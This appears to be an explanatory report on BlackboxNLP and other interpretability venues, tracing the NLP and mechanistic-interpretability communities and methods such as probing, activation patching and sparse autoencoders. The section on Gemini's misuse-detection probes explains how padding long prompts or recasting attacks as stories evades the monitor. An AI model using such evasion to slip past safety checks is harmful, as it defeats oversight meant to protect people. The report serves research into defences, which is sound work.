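# BlackboxNLP among interpretability venues, and its influence on AI safety research

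## BlackboxNLP and the other places where interpretability research is presented

BlackboxNLP, the Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP, covers how neural language models work internally. NLP is natural language processing, the study of computer systems that handle human language. The workshop has met every year since 2018 alongside a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Since 2024, researchers have founded other workshops on the same subject at machine-learning conferences. Many of the founders belong to a second community, which began studying model internals out of concern about AI safety and calls its work mechanistic interpretability.

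Interpretability research exists because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the network does its task well, and a person can't tell how the network works by reading the parameters. Developers can measure how often a model is right without knowing how it reaches its answers.

Most of the methods in this report work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. For example, a model given "the keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". To find where the model represents the plural, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property (here singular or plural) from the activations. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher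 runs the model on "the key to the cabinet", copies some of the resulting activations into the run on "the keys to the cabinet", and checks whether the model now predicts "is". If so, those activations help cause the choice of verb. By repeating the swap across the network, researchers can identify a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a particular behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a readable meaning, such as "plural noun". Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, such as one that points from singular towards plural. All of these techniques need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can apply them freely only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

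### BlackboxNLP from 2018 to 2026

Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University and Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University, organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop in October 2018 at EMNLP, an ACL conference on empirical methods in NLP. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports that the workshop received 75 submissions and that more than 600 of the conference's attendees signed up. Neural networks had recently become dominant in NLP, and the organisers complained that systems had grown more accurate but harder to understand.

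The organisers wanted ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience, and the first programme drew on several of these fields. One group tested a question-answering model on problems adapted from theory-of-mind experiments, which test whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Others looked for parts of speech and sentence structure in a network's internal states. Some trained networks on formal languages, which are artificial languages with rules simple and fully known enough that the experimenter can say exactly what a correct solution would be. Others redesigned networks to make their intermediate steps easier to read. The best paper award went to a study that used probes to follow subject–verb agreement through a language model, then used the probes' errors to correct the model's internal states.

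Probing and doubts about it were both common at that first meeting. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes could recover grammatical tags quite accurately even from a network with random parameters. The random states still encoded which words were nearby, and a probe can learn to map words to tags on its own. Alishahi and colleagues concluded that a successful probe does not automatically prove that the model has learned any syntax.

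In 2020 the ACL added a track for interpretability and analysis to its main conference. Since then, NLP interpretability researchers have been able to choose between the more prestigious main conference and the BlackboxNLP workshop, which has a specialist audience. The main conference was still covering the subject in 2026, when it held a panel on academic and industry perspectives on explaining large language models. Linzen, by then at New York University and Google, was one of the panellists.

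The eighth workshop met in Suzhou, China, on 9 November 2025. It received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three papers from teams in a shared task (BlackboxNLP, 2025). A shared task is a competition in which everyone works on the same problem with the same measure of success. The problem was to locate circuits and causal variables in language models. A causal variable is an intermediate quantity that the model computes on the way to its answer. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Verna Dankers of McGill University gave the invited talks.

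The scope had shifted since 2018. Mechanistic interpretability now came first in the organisers' list of fifteen topics, which also included steering, memorisation and the reasoning of large language models. The accepted papers still included linguistic work, such as studies of Chinese classifiers (words required between a number and a noun) and ambiguous plural pronouns, alongside studies of jailbreaks and sycophancy.

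The ninth edition belonged to EMNLP 2026 in Budapest, in late October. All eight of the organisers whom BlackboxNLP listed in its announcement hold university positions or are doctoral students, at institutions in the United States, Israel, the Netherlands, Croatia and Germany. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* set out three ways to take part:

- Archival papers of up to eight pages, which report finished and unpublished work. Reviewers and authors do not know each other's names (double-blind review), and accepted papers appear in the ACL Anthology, the society's permanent online library.
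- Non-archival extended abstracts of two pages. These may describe work in progress or work that has already appeared somewhere else. They stay out of the proceedings, and authors need not hide their names.
- Papers of up to six pages, also under double-blind review, for a new track on reproducibility and reliability.

The organisers justified the new track with a concern similar to that of 2018. They wrote that popular analysis methods can yield plausible-looking explanations even for randomly initialised networks, and that some effects reported in older models such as BERT and GPT-2 may hold only for particular models or datasets. They asked authors to repeat established results with random baselines, report effect sizes, and test models and data that the original studies had not covered. Participants in a companion BlackboxNLP Reproducibility Challenge were asked to do the same for recent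 NLP papers, and to remove parts of a method one at a time to see which matter. The organisers acknowledged that such work is hard to publish elsewhere.

### Tutorials

ACL conferences also offer tutorials on interpretability, which run for a few hours and assume little specialist knowledge. At ACL 2020, Yonatan Belinkov, Sebastian Gehrmann and Ellie Pavlick taught *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*. They covered probing classifiers, behavioural test suites (sets of inputs that each check one ability) and interactive visualisation. Belinkov later helped organise BlackboxNLP.

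A tutorial at EACL 2024, the conference of ACL's European chapter, covered interpretability methods for the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Alishahi and the other presenters began with how general-purpose explanation methods can mislead when researchers apply them to Transformers. They then covered methods that measure how information from different words mixes inside the network, and finally causal methods for finding the part of a network responsible for a task. That last topic amounts to circuit analysis, so by 2024 ACL audiences were learning techniques that the mechanistic interpretability community also regarded as its own.

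The mechanistic interpretability community has relied more on online teaching. The organisers of its first workshop credited much of the field's growth to introductory guides, coding exercises and free software, which let newcomers run experiments early on.

### Workshops at machine-learning conferences

That first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its organisers defined the field as reverse engineering the algorithms that a network implements into a form people can understand, often by finding circuits in its parameters and activations. They came from universities (Oxford, Tel Aviv, Berkeley and MIT), Google DeepMind and a smaller research group. They saw industry and academia working in separate circles, with slightly different notation and terminology, and hoped to bring the two together.

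The organizers accepted 93 papers and gave cash prizes to the best. The speakers were David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun and Chris Olah. Olah was a central figure in the Circuits articles, with which researchers at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, had launched much of this work. Naomi Saphra, who had presented at the first BlackboxNLP six years earlier, was on the panel. In the call for papers, the organizers welcomed negative results and software as well as new findings, and asked whether mechanistic methods could beat simpler ones, such as fine-tuning (further training of the model), in a fair comparison on a real task.

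A second edition followed at NeurIPS 2025, which along with ICML is one of the two largest machine-learning conferences, and the organisers returned to ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the 2025 edition. They planned the 2026 programme around the field's disagreement between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Roughly, the pragmatic camp wants whatever knowledge of a network's internals helps with a practical problem, while the ambitious camp still aims for a thorough account of how networks compute.

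Other workshops have covered narrower parts of the subject. MINT, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on interventions in foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), was about changing models as much as understanding them. Its organisers asked for papers of up to four pages on probing, on edits to a model's knowledge or behaviour, and on fine-tuning that saves computation by adjusting only a small share of the parameters. The Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 had one track for new work and another for papers that ICML had already accepted, which were not reviewed again.

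The organisers of these workshops must submit a new proposal for each edition, and acceptance is not guaranteed. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals and accepted 102. One of the accepted workshops, "Interpretability as a Science", meets in Sydney in December 2026, and its stated aim is to give the study of large language models rigorous foundations. BlackboxNLP's organisers also have to apply each year, but their workshop has been accepted at an ACL conference nine times in a row.

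### The alignment forums

Much mechanistic interpretability work first appears outside conferences. Safety researchers post results, often unfinished ones, on the websites LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and the AI Alignment Forum, which followed in 2018, and argue about them in the comments. Anyone can join LessWrong, but only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, whose posts also appear on LessWrong. A post can reach readers the day it is finished, whereas papers for the 2026 BlackboxNLP were due in July for an October meeting. However, neither site has formal peer review, and academics who search only the published literature may never find the posts.

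The forums and the workshops are connected. The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop advertised their call for papers to forum readers, and a researcher can post a result on a forum in spring and submit a fuller version to a workshop in summer. People disagree about whether BlackboxNLP and the newer workshops should merge.

### Comparing the venues

| Venue | First year | Latest size | Review | Archival | Main audience |
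|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP | 2018 | 99 submissions; 28 full papers and 26 abstracts accepted (2025) | Double-blind for papers, not for abstracts | Papers yes, abstracts no | NLP researchers and computational linguists |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | 2024 | Over 600 attendees (2025); 93 papers accepted (2024) | Double-blind (2024) | No | Machine-learning and AI safety researchers |
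| MINT | 2024 | – | Double-blind | No | Machine-learning researchers who edit or adapt models |
| Actionable Interpretability | 2025 | – | Double-blind for new work | No | Machine-learning researchers interested in practical uses |
| LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum | 2009 and 2018 | Open all year | No formal peer review | No | AI safety researchers |

Submission and acceptance counts at these venues measure different things, so the size column is not a ranking of popularity. The counts differ mainly because the venues differ in what authors must give up when a paper is accepted. In August 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) was taking submissions and expressly welcomed papers under review at the NeurIPS main conference. A paper accepted by both could stay in both, and it was then counted in both sets of statistics. BlackboxNLP also allows double submission if the other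 venue agrees, but an author whose paper enters its archival track must then withdraw it from the other venue, according to the BlackboxNLP website. Someone who hopes for a place at a main conference therefore has good reason not to submit to that track, but can submit to the ICML or NeurIPS workshop without giving up the main conference.

BlackboxNLP's abstracts are closer than its papers to what the machine-learning workshops accept, because authors can still publish the work elsewhere. However, the abstracts are two pages long, compared with four or eight for the papers at ICML 2024, and they can describe work that has already been published. The total of 99 submissions in 2025 includes both abstracts and papers whose authors were willing to forgo publishing them elsewhere.

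The machine-learning workshops' figures are also hard to compare from year to year. In 2024 the organisers at ICML did not accept work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted. Two years later, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), they invited papers already accepted by the ICML main conference and papers under review at NeurIPS. A looser rule brings in more submissions even if the number of researchers stays the same.

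Attendance figures are also an unreliable guide, because they measure different things. The "more than 600" reported for BlackboxNLP in 2018 is the number of conference-goers who signed up beforehand, while the "over 600" reported for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2025 is an estimate of how many people came.

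## Two views on whether the field should share its venues

The disagreement about venues began with how the two communities formed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a paper for that year's BlackboxNLP, trace the split to a group of researchers who moved from images to language without meeting the people already working on interpretability in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked in that field before the newer community existed. They are critical of the newer community, but they discussed the paper with two of its leading figures, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Chris Olah.

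### How two communities came to study the same models

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" after starting OpenAI's interpretability team. Most machine-learning research then concerned images, and the usual way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect its decision. Many researchers distrusted these maps. Olah later recalled wanting a name that would persuade people to look at interpretability again, people like a senior colleague at Google Brain who had dismissed all of it because of saliency maps. The Circuits articles, which began in March 2020, tried instead to explain how a network's parameters implement an algorithm.

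This was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers had used saliency maps only occasionally. Since about 2016 they had studied language models through probes, individual neurons and attention patterns (which show the words a model uses at each step), and they had often checked their findings by intervening on the network. When Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, the subject already had its own workshop and a track at ACL's main conference.

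The people who followed Anthropic's work mostly came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Many believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only meetings. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that the group mistook NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many NLP researchers didn't know about the new community. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability also began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could miss earlier work.

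Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this history left "mechanistic" with four meanings:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. An example is the work on induction heads, in which Anthropic researchers explained how a model continues "ABABA" with "B". Some of its components search for an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever came after it.
- Broad technical: any study of a model's internals, causal or not. A probe that reads singular or plural from activations qualifies, even if nobody has checked that the model uses the information.
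- Narrow cultural: research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever the method. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on a technique called ROME. The guide classed ROME itself, which uses patching to edit a model's factual knowledge, as non-mechanistic.
- Broad cultural: all interpretability research, at least on language models. NLP researchers use the word this way when they adopt it for the kind of work they were already doing.

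Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, in which an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output. The usual explanation of induction heads would not qualify, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern. In practice, use of the term "mechanistic" has mostly become broader. It now covers some gradient-based methods, the same family as the saliency maps that Olah wanted to distinguish his work from.

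### The case for shared venues

Supporters of shared venues complain mainly that newcomers keep rediscovering old results. Several NLP researchers said so publicly in 2023. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a new paper on reading and controlling models' representations and called it important, but objected that it ignored about five years of research on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines.

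Activation patching is one of their examples. Nanda dated it to 2022 in his guide, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in language models. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used it to study how models handle negation and relations between word meanings, and presented their work at BlackboxNLP.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar history. Anthropic's promising results in 2023 quickly led to many follow-up papers, but NLP researchers had worked on sparse representations since at least 2018, when Anant Subramanian and colleagues published a method for making word vectors sparse and interpretable.

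Known weaknesses of probes also reappeared in sparse autoencoders. BlackboxNLP's first audience had heard that probes can succeed on an untrained network, and in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing each probe on a control task with arbitrary labels, to see how much the probe could learn by itself. A sparse autoencoder feature can likewise track a concept without affecting the model's answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reports mixed results for sparse autoencoders as general-purpose probes. Much like the earlier literature, it recommends comparing them with baselines that receive equal supervision and equal freedom to select features.

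Reviewers who know this record could ask for the missing citations and controls before a paper appears. Belinkov therefore invited mechanistic interpretability researchers in 2023 to submit to BlackboxNLP and to the interpretability tracks at ACL's conferences. He argued that sharing conferences would help the field grow even if people disagreed about methods. That year's workshop, in Singapore, included a panel on mechanistic interpretability and two invited talks (BlackboxNLP, 2023). Nanda conceded in that discussion that his community's new interest in peer review had not reached the specialised NLP venues. There were exceptions, including one of Nanda's own papers in the same workshop's proceedings. But a year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic interpretability researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP.

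The examples show that the two communities' work overlapped. They are weaker evidence that ACL reviewers would have prevented the duplication, since reviewers can also miss earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, and that the later induction-heads research went further by explaining how pairs of them work together. They also note that the newer community more often backs its claims about attention with causal tests.

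### The case for separate venues

Nanda wrote in his guide that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture, research taste and way of weighing evidence. He did not try to define it by its methods. Much of the difference comes from the field's purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a podcast interview, is about how such research could make AI safer, and many of Nanda's colleagues entered the field to do that. They want to know whether a finding would help prevent a disaster, and reviewers chosen for their knowledge of NLP are not especially qualified to judge that.

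People argue about this question directly on the forums. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* is the transcript of a 2023 debate between a critic and a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo. The critic, who had written a long post against almost every theory of how interpretability reduces risk, began by claiming that using interpretability to check a model for deception is out of reach. Such an argument would be an unusual submission to a language processing conference, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding what to work on.

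The forums were fast and informal, which also suited how the community worked. When Nanda and others founded their own workshop at ICML in 2024, they tried to keep some of this openness. They welcomed negative results, position pieces and "distillations", which explain existing work more clearly. Nanda described the workshop as a late sign that academia was accepting the field. In that sense it brought the community closer to academia, even though it was separate from BlackboxNLP.

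Some safety researchers had doubted whether they should publish at all, because knowledge of how models work might help developers build more powerful models before anyone knew how to make them safe. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the question in a 2023 forum post, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as evidence of the worry. Chan helped organise the public workshop at ICML the following year, so he evidently did not think the risk ruled out open meetings.

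ACL's preprint policy was a more practical obstacle. It restricted how authors could post and publicise a paper while it was under review, which gave people used to sharing work immediately a reason to publish elsewhere. NLP researchers complained too. Michael Saxon argued that the rules disadvantaged early-career researchers relative to those who published at machine-learning conferences. ACL dropped the policy in 2024.

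Many mechanistic interpretability researchers would probably have preferred the machine-learning conferences anyway. The field began with image models, and some of its best-known results do not involve language. Nanda's study of grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, examined a small network that learned modular addition. Nanda rewrote it for peer review, hoping to interest academics, and it appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a general machine-learning conference.

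Some of these reasons are weaker than they were in 2023. BlackboxNLP now accepts papers regardless of when their preprints appeared, and its organisers invite opinion pieces and negative results. But a workshop submission still takes months to appear, and an annual meeting about language is a poor fit for research on images or arithmetic.

### What the two sides dispute

Part of the disagreement is only about what "mechanistic" means, which has no bearing on whether a probing study is sound. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, reserves the word for work that starts from a network's basic components and builds up. It places probing under "concept-based" interpretability, in which researchers start with a concept and look for it in the model. By 2026 many safety researchers used "mechanistic" for any study of a model's internals,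 and called the older reverse-engineering programme "ambitious".

The word "illusion" has caused a more substantive argument. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a model's activations can change its answer through a pathway that is normally dormant. They called this an illusion because the researcher seems to have found the mechanism but has not. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects arise naturally from how a model arranges its representations, and so reveal something true about the model. The disagreement is about what a successful patch proves, and it does not divide the two communities, since Geiger co-wrote both papers.

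The dispute over credit matters because money and careers depend on who gets it. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that prospective doctoral students ask for the subject by name. Researchers who developed a method early lose out if a fast-growing field credits it to someone else.

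The two sides also differ over standards of evidence. Academics are used to having anonymous reviewers check a result before they rely on it, while forum users do much of their checking in the comments after publication. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that several measurements in the field come from institutions' self-published reports on proprietary models. Outsiders can examine the methods but can't easily repeat the experiments without access to the models.

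Safety researchers also disagree among themselves about the purpose of interpretability research, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted towards more practical goals in 2025. Still, nearly all of them would judge the work partly by its effect on safety, while many NLP researchers would not. A study of Chinese classifiers, for example, can be excellent linguistics without having any bearing on catastrophic risk.

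A shared venue would help most with credit, because reviewers can require missing citations. It would help less with evidence, because reviewers can demand a baseline but can't give outsiders access to a company's model. It would probably do little about differences in purpose, since people can attend the same workshop for different reasons.

### Signs of convergence

So far, the two communities have shared organisers and authors more than venues. Nanda and Chan organised the 2024 ICML workshop with Geiger and Mor Geva, who had both published at ACL venues. Belinkov and Aaron Mueller, who organise BlackboxNLP, each had a paper at that workshop.

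Subjects and methods have also crossed over. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark that measures how interpretable a sparse autoencoder is, using pairs of contrasting stories. An NLP laboratory in Darmstadt has built free software for running and repeating mechanistic interpretability experiments. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the software by reproducing two established studies. In a 2023 blog post, Nanda described attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many activation swaps at once. A paper at BlackboxNLP 2024 reported that attribution patching outperformed an automated method for finding circuits. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) cites both the post and the paper.

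But mixed teams do not always choose BlackboxNLP. For *Metrics for Implicit Planning in LLMs and Their Application to Rhyme Generation* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), academics in Potsdam and Utrecht worked with Nanda and another Google DeepMind researcher. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is by a presenter of the EACL 2024 tutorial and a researcher who had worked on Anthropic's studies of Claude. Both papers appeared at ICLR.

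### The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

BlackboxNLP's organisers tried more deliberately to connect the two literatures with their 2026 Reproducibility Challenge. In the call, they cited two LessWrong posts alongside papers from ACL venues. In one post, Nanda and two colleagues reported that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, are hard to use in practice. In the other, Wes Gurnee criticised the errors that sparse autoencoders make when they reconstruct activations. The organisers treated both posts as evidence about which methods work, although neither had been formally peer reviewed. They also cited a more favourable result from their own circle, an EMNLP 2025 paper in which Dana Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features.

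Participants had until the end of July 2026 to re-examine a published paper under one or more of four themes: baselines, ablation (removing parts of the method), generalisability, and benchmarking and evaluation. For baselines, they could compare the method with random baselines or with stronger or better-tuned alternatives. For benchmarking and evaluation, they could measure success in other ways, for example by asking people whether they find the method useful.

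The organisers modelled the challenge on the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which NeurIPS adopted as an official track for 2026, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026). Researchers can now also submit this kind of work to a general machine-learning conference.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), written for BlackboxNLP's reproducibility track, covers all four themes. It tested a well-known result that Anthropic had published on its own website in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku can finish the couplet with "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. They concluded that the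 model had planned its rhyme.

Jacopin tried this kind of intervention on four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, feature set and rhyme. In each combination it worked at only one position, as it had in Claude, but that position was at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme. Random features also had their greatest effect there, so the location alone is weak evidence about planning. Intervening at the line break changed the start of the next line instead. In one set of tests, the injected word began 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme at the end was unaffected.

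These tests all depended on having found the right features. Jacopin therefore also used activation patching, which doesn't require finding features, to replace one model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper also shows how much a result can depend on choices that authors may not report. Swapping one injected feature for another raised the effect in one model from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, though the injected word still had less than a 1% chance of appearing. Anthropic's report gave neither baseline probabilities nor the strength of its interventions, and Jacopin recommends that authors publish such figures.

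None of this shows that Claude improvises its rhymes. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models in the study. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although even the large ones seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

Jacopin does not say whether the workshop accepted the paper, but credits its three anonymous reviewers with much of the final version. One objected that features injected at the end of the prompt can directly influence the next word, so Jacopin added the random-feature test. The reviewers also questioned whether the original experiment, with one prompt and 20 lines per condition, was large enough to detect an effect, and Jacopin reran it with 8,640 lines in total. The earlier version had concluded that the small models improvise. After the reviews, Jacopin claimed only that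 the tests had not found a plan.

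## What has passed from the workshop into safety research

BlackboxNLP and the researchers around it could have influenced safety research through methods, through particular papers and tools, or through shared tests of which methods work. Each would leave different evidence:

- **Methods from the wider NLP interpretability community.** Safety researchers would use them, and citations or shared authors would connect that use to the NLP work. Use alone is weak evidence, because two groups can invent a simple method independently.
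- **Papers and tools published at BlackboxNLP.** Safety researchers would build on them, and would have been less likely to do so without the workshop.
- **Shared tests.** People who did not take part would adopt or drop a method because of its scores.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. A second formula turns this score s into a probability p:

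s = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, and training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A prompt has three tokens (words or pieces of words), with activations (1, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying by the weights gives 2, 5 and −1, which average 2. Adding b gives s = 1, so p is about 0.73. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags the prompt.

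An accurate probe may have learned the task by itself instead of reading something the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They started from the random-network baseline that Zhang and Bowman had presented at the first BlackboxNLP. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real one, and called the difference selectivity.

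On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Judged by the real tags alone, the two probes would have seemed equally informative.

Safety researchers still use this baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, explains control tasks and gives the formula for selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to the written reasoning of two open-weight models. Its probes predict whether an internal state, when patched into another run, will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could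 do well just by recognising a state's position. The control probes are therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis beat them. This is the clearest link between the workshop and later research, because a 2018 finding helped to motivate the 2019 method.

Frontier laboratories use probes for a different purpose, to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Checking every prompt with a second language model takes a lot of computation. A probe adds very little, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. Google drew on the findings for the probes it has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

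The main difficulty was prompt length. If the three-token prompt above also contained 97 harmless tokens that each scored 0, the average would fall from 2 to 0.06 and p to about 0.28, so the probe would miss the attack. Using the highest token score instead would give a p of 0.98, but a single misleading word could then cause a false alarm. In practice, a linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, and one of the probes that relied on maximum scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

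Kramár and colleagues settled on a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Its overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 2.6%. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the prompts gave an error of 2.0%, at more than 10,000 times the cost. Sending Gemini only the 8% of prompts that were hardest for the probe to classify gave a lower error than either method alone, though with wide error bars. The probe is far from a complete defence, since it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

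Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to 2016 work by two machine-learning researchers, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. They do not cite Hewitt and Liang, Belinkov, or any BlackboxNLP paper, though they do cite older NLP research for the idea of taking a maximum over short stretches of text. Hewitt and Liang also list Alain and Bengio among the first to use linear probes, alongside two NLP groups from the same year, so the credit is reasonable and probes did not come from NLP alone.

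Omitting control tasks is also easier to defend here than in a study of grammar. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what a model represents, whereas Google wanted to catch attacks, and a probe that catches them on unfamiliar prompts is useful whatever it has learned. Kramár and colleagues checked for memorisation more directly, by testing on kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. The deployment is therefore good evidence that probes matter for safety, but weak evidence that NLP researchers' work on them influenced Google.

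### Papers and tools published at BlackboxNLP

Nanda's paper at the 2023 workshop helps to explain when linear probes work. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small language model on sequences of moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's black and white discs by enclosing them. The model learned to predict legal moves, although its training data included no description of the board. The group could recover the discs' positions from the model's activations, but only with non-linear probes. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached 75% accuracy.

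In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than the disc's colour, which Li's group had looked for. Since the turn alternates, the direction in the activations that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next, and a linear probe for colour can't account for the change. Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". On 1,000 unseen games, accuracy reached 99.6%, slightly above the best non-linear probe for colour (98.7%). On an untrained network, a linear probe never exceeded 37%.

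"Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models" (Nanda et al., 2023) cited Belinkov's warning that probes show correlation and not causation, and then tested whether a model trained on Othello games used the board information its probe had found. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, Nanda's group added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. A more complicated editing method from Li's group had left 0.12. The board representation did not fully explain the predictions, however, because late in the game the model often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board.

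The result is evidence that steering can change what a model treats as true. It also led to further academic research. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiments to seven language models and found stronger evidence that such models learn the board. But Nanda was already a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, so safety researchers didn't need BlackboxNLP to learn of the work.

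The 2024 proceedings include Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. Four of its ten authors, Nanda, Kramár, Rohin Shah and Arthur Conmy, also wrote the Gemini probe paper with three others. These four evidently knew of the workshop, though they did not cite its papers on probes.

A year later, another tool presented at the workshop, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), used some components from Gemma Scope. It is a free library for finding circuits made of readable features. Michael Hanna is at the University of Amsterdam, and his three co-authors are at Anthropic. The library uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a model from that part's input. It calculates how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the answer, then draws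 the result as a graph. Users can remove minor connections, label what remains, and change features to check their interpretation.

For example, Gemma 2 completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Hanna and colleagues found features for Texas between Dallas and the answer in the graph. They reversed and amplified these features. They also took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland and multiplied them by ten. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

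The library made this kind of analysis possible on models of up to 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion with earlier free software. It has limits that matter for safety work. The calculation holds the model's attention fixed, so it often misses the features that determine which words the model attends to. Each graph also explains only one prompt, and nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs to explain a whole task. Hanna and colleagues note that researchers have traced individual cases of refusals, jailbreaks and misleading written reasoning, but have not used circuits to study any of these systematically.

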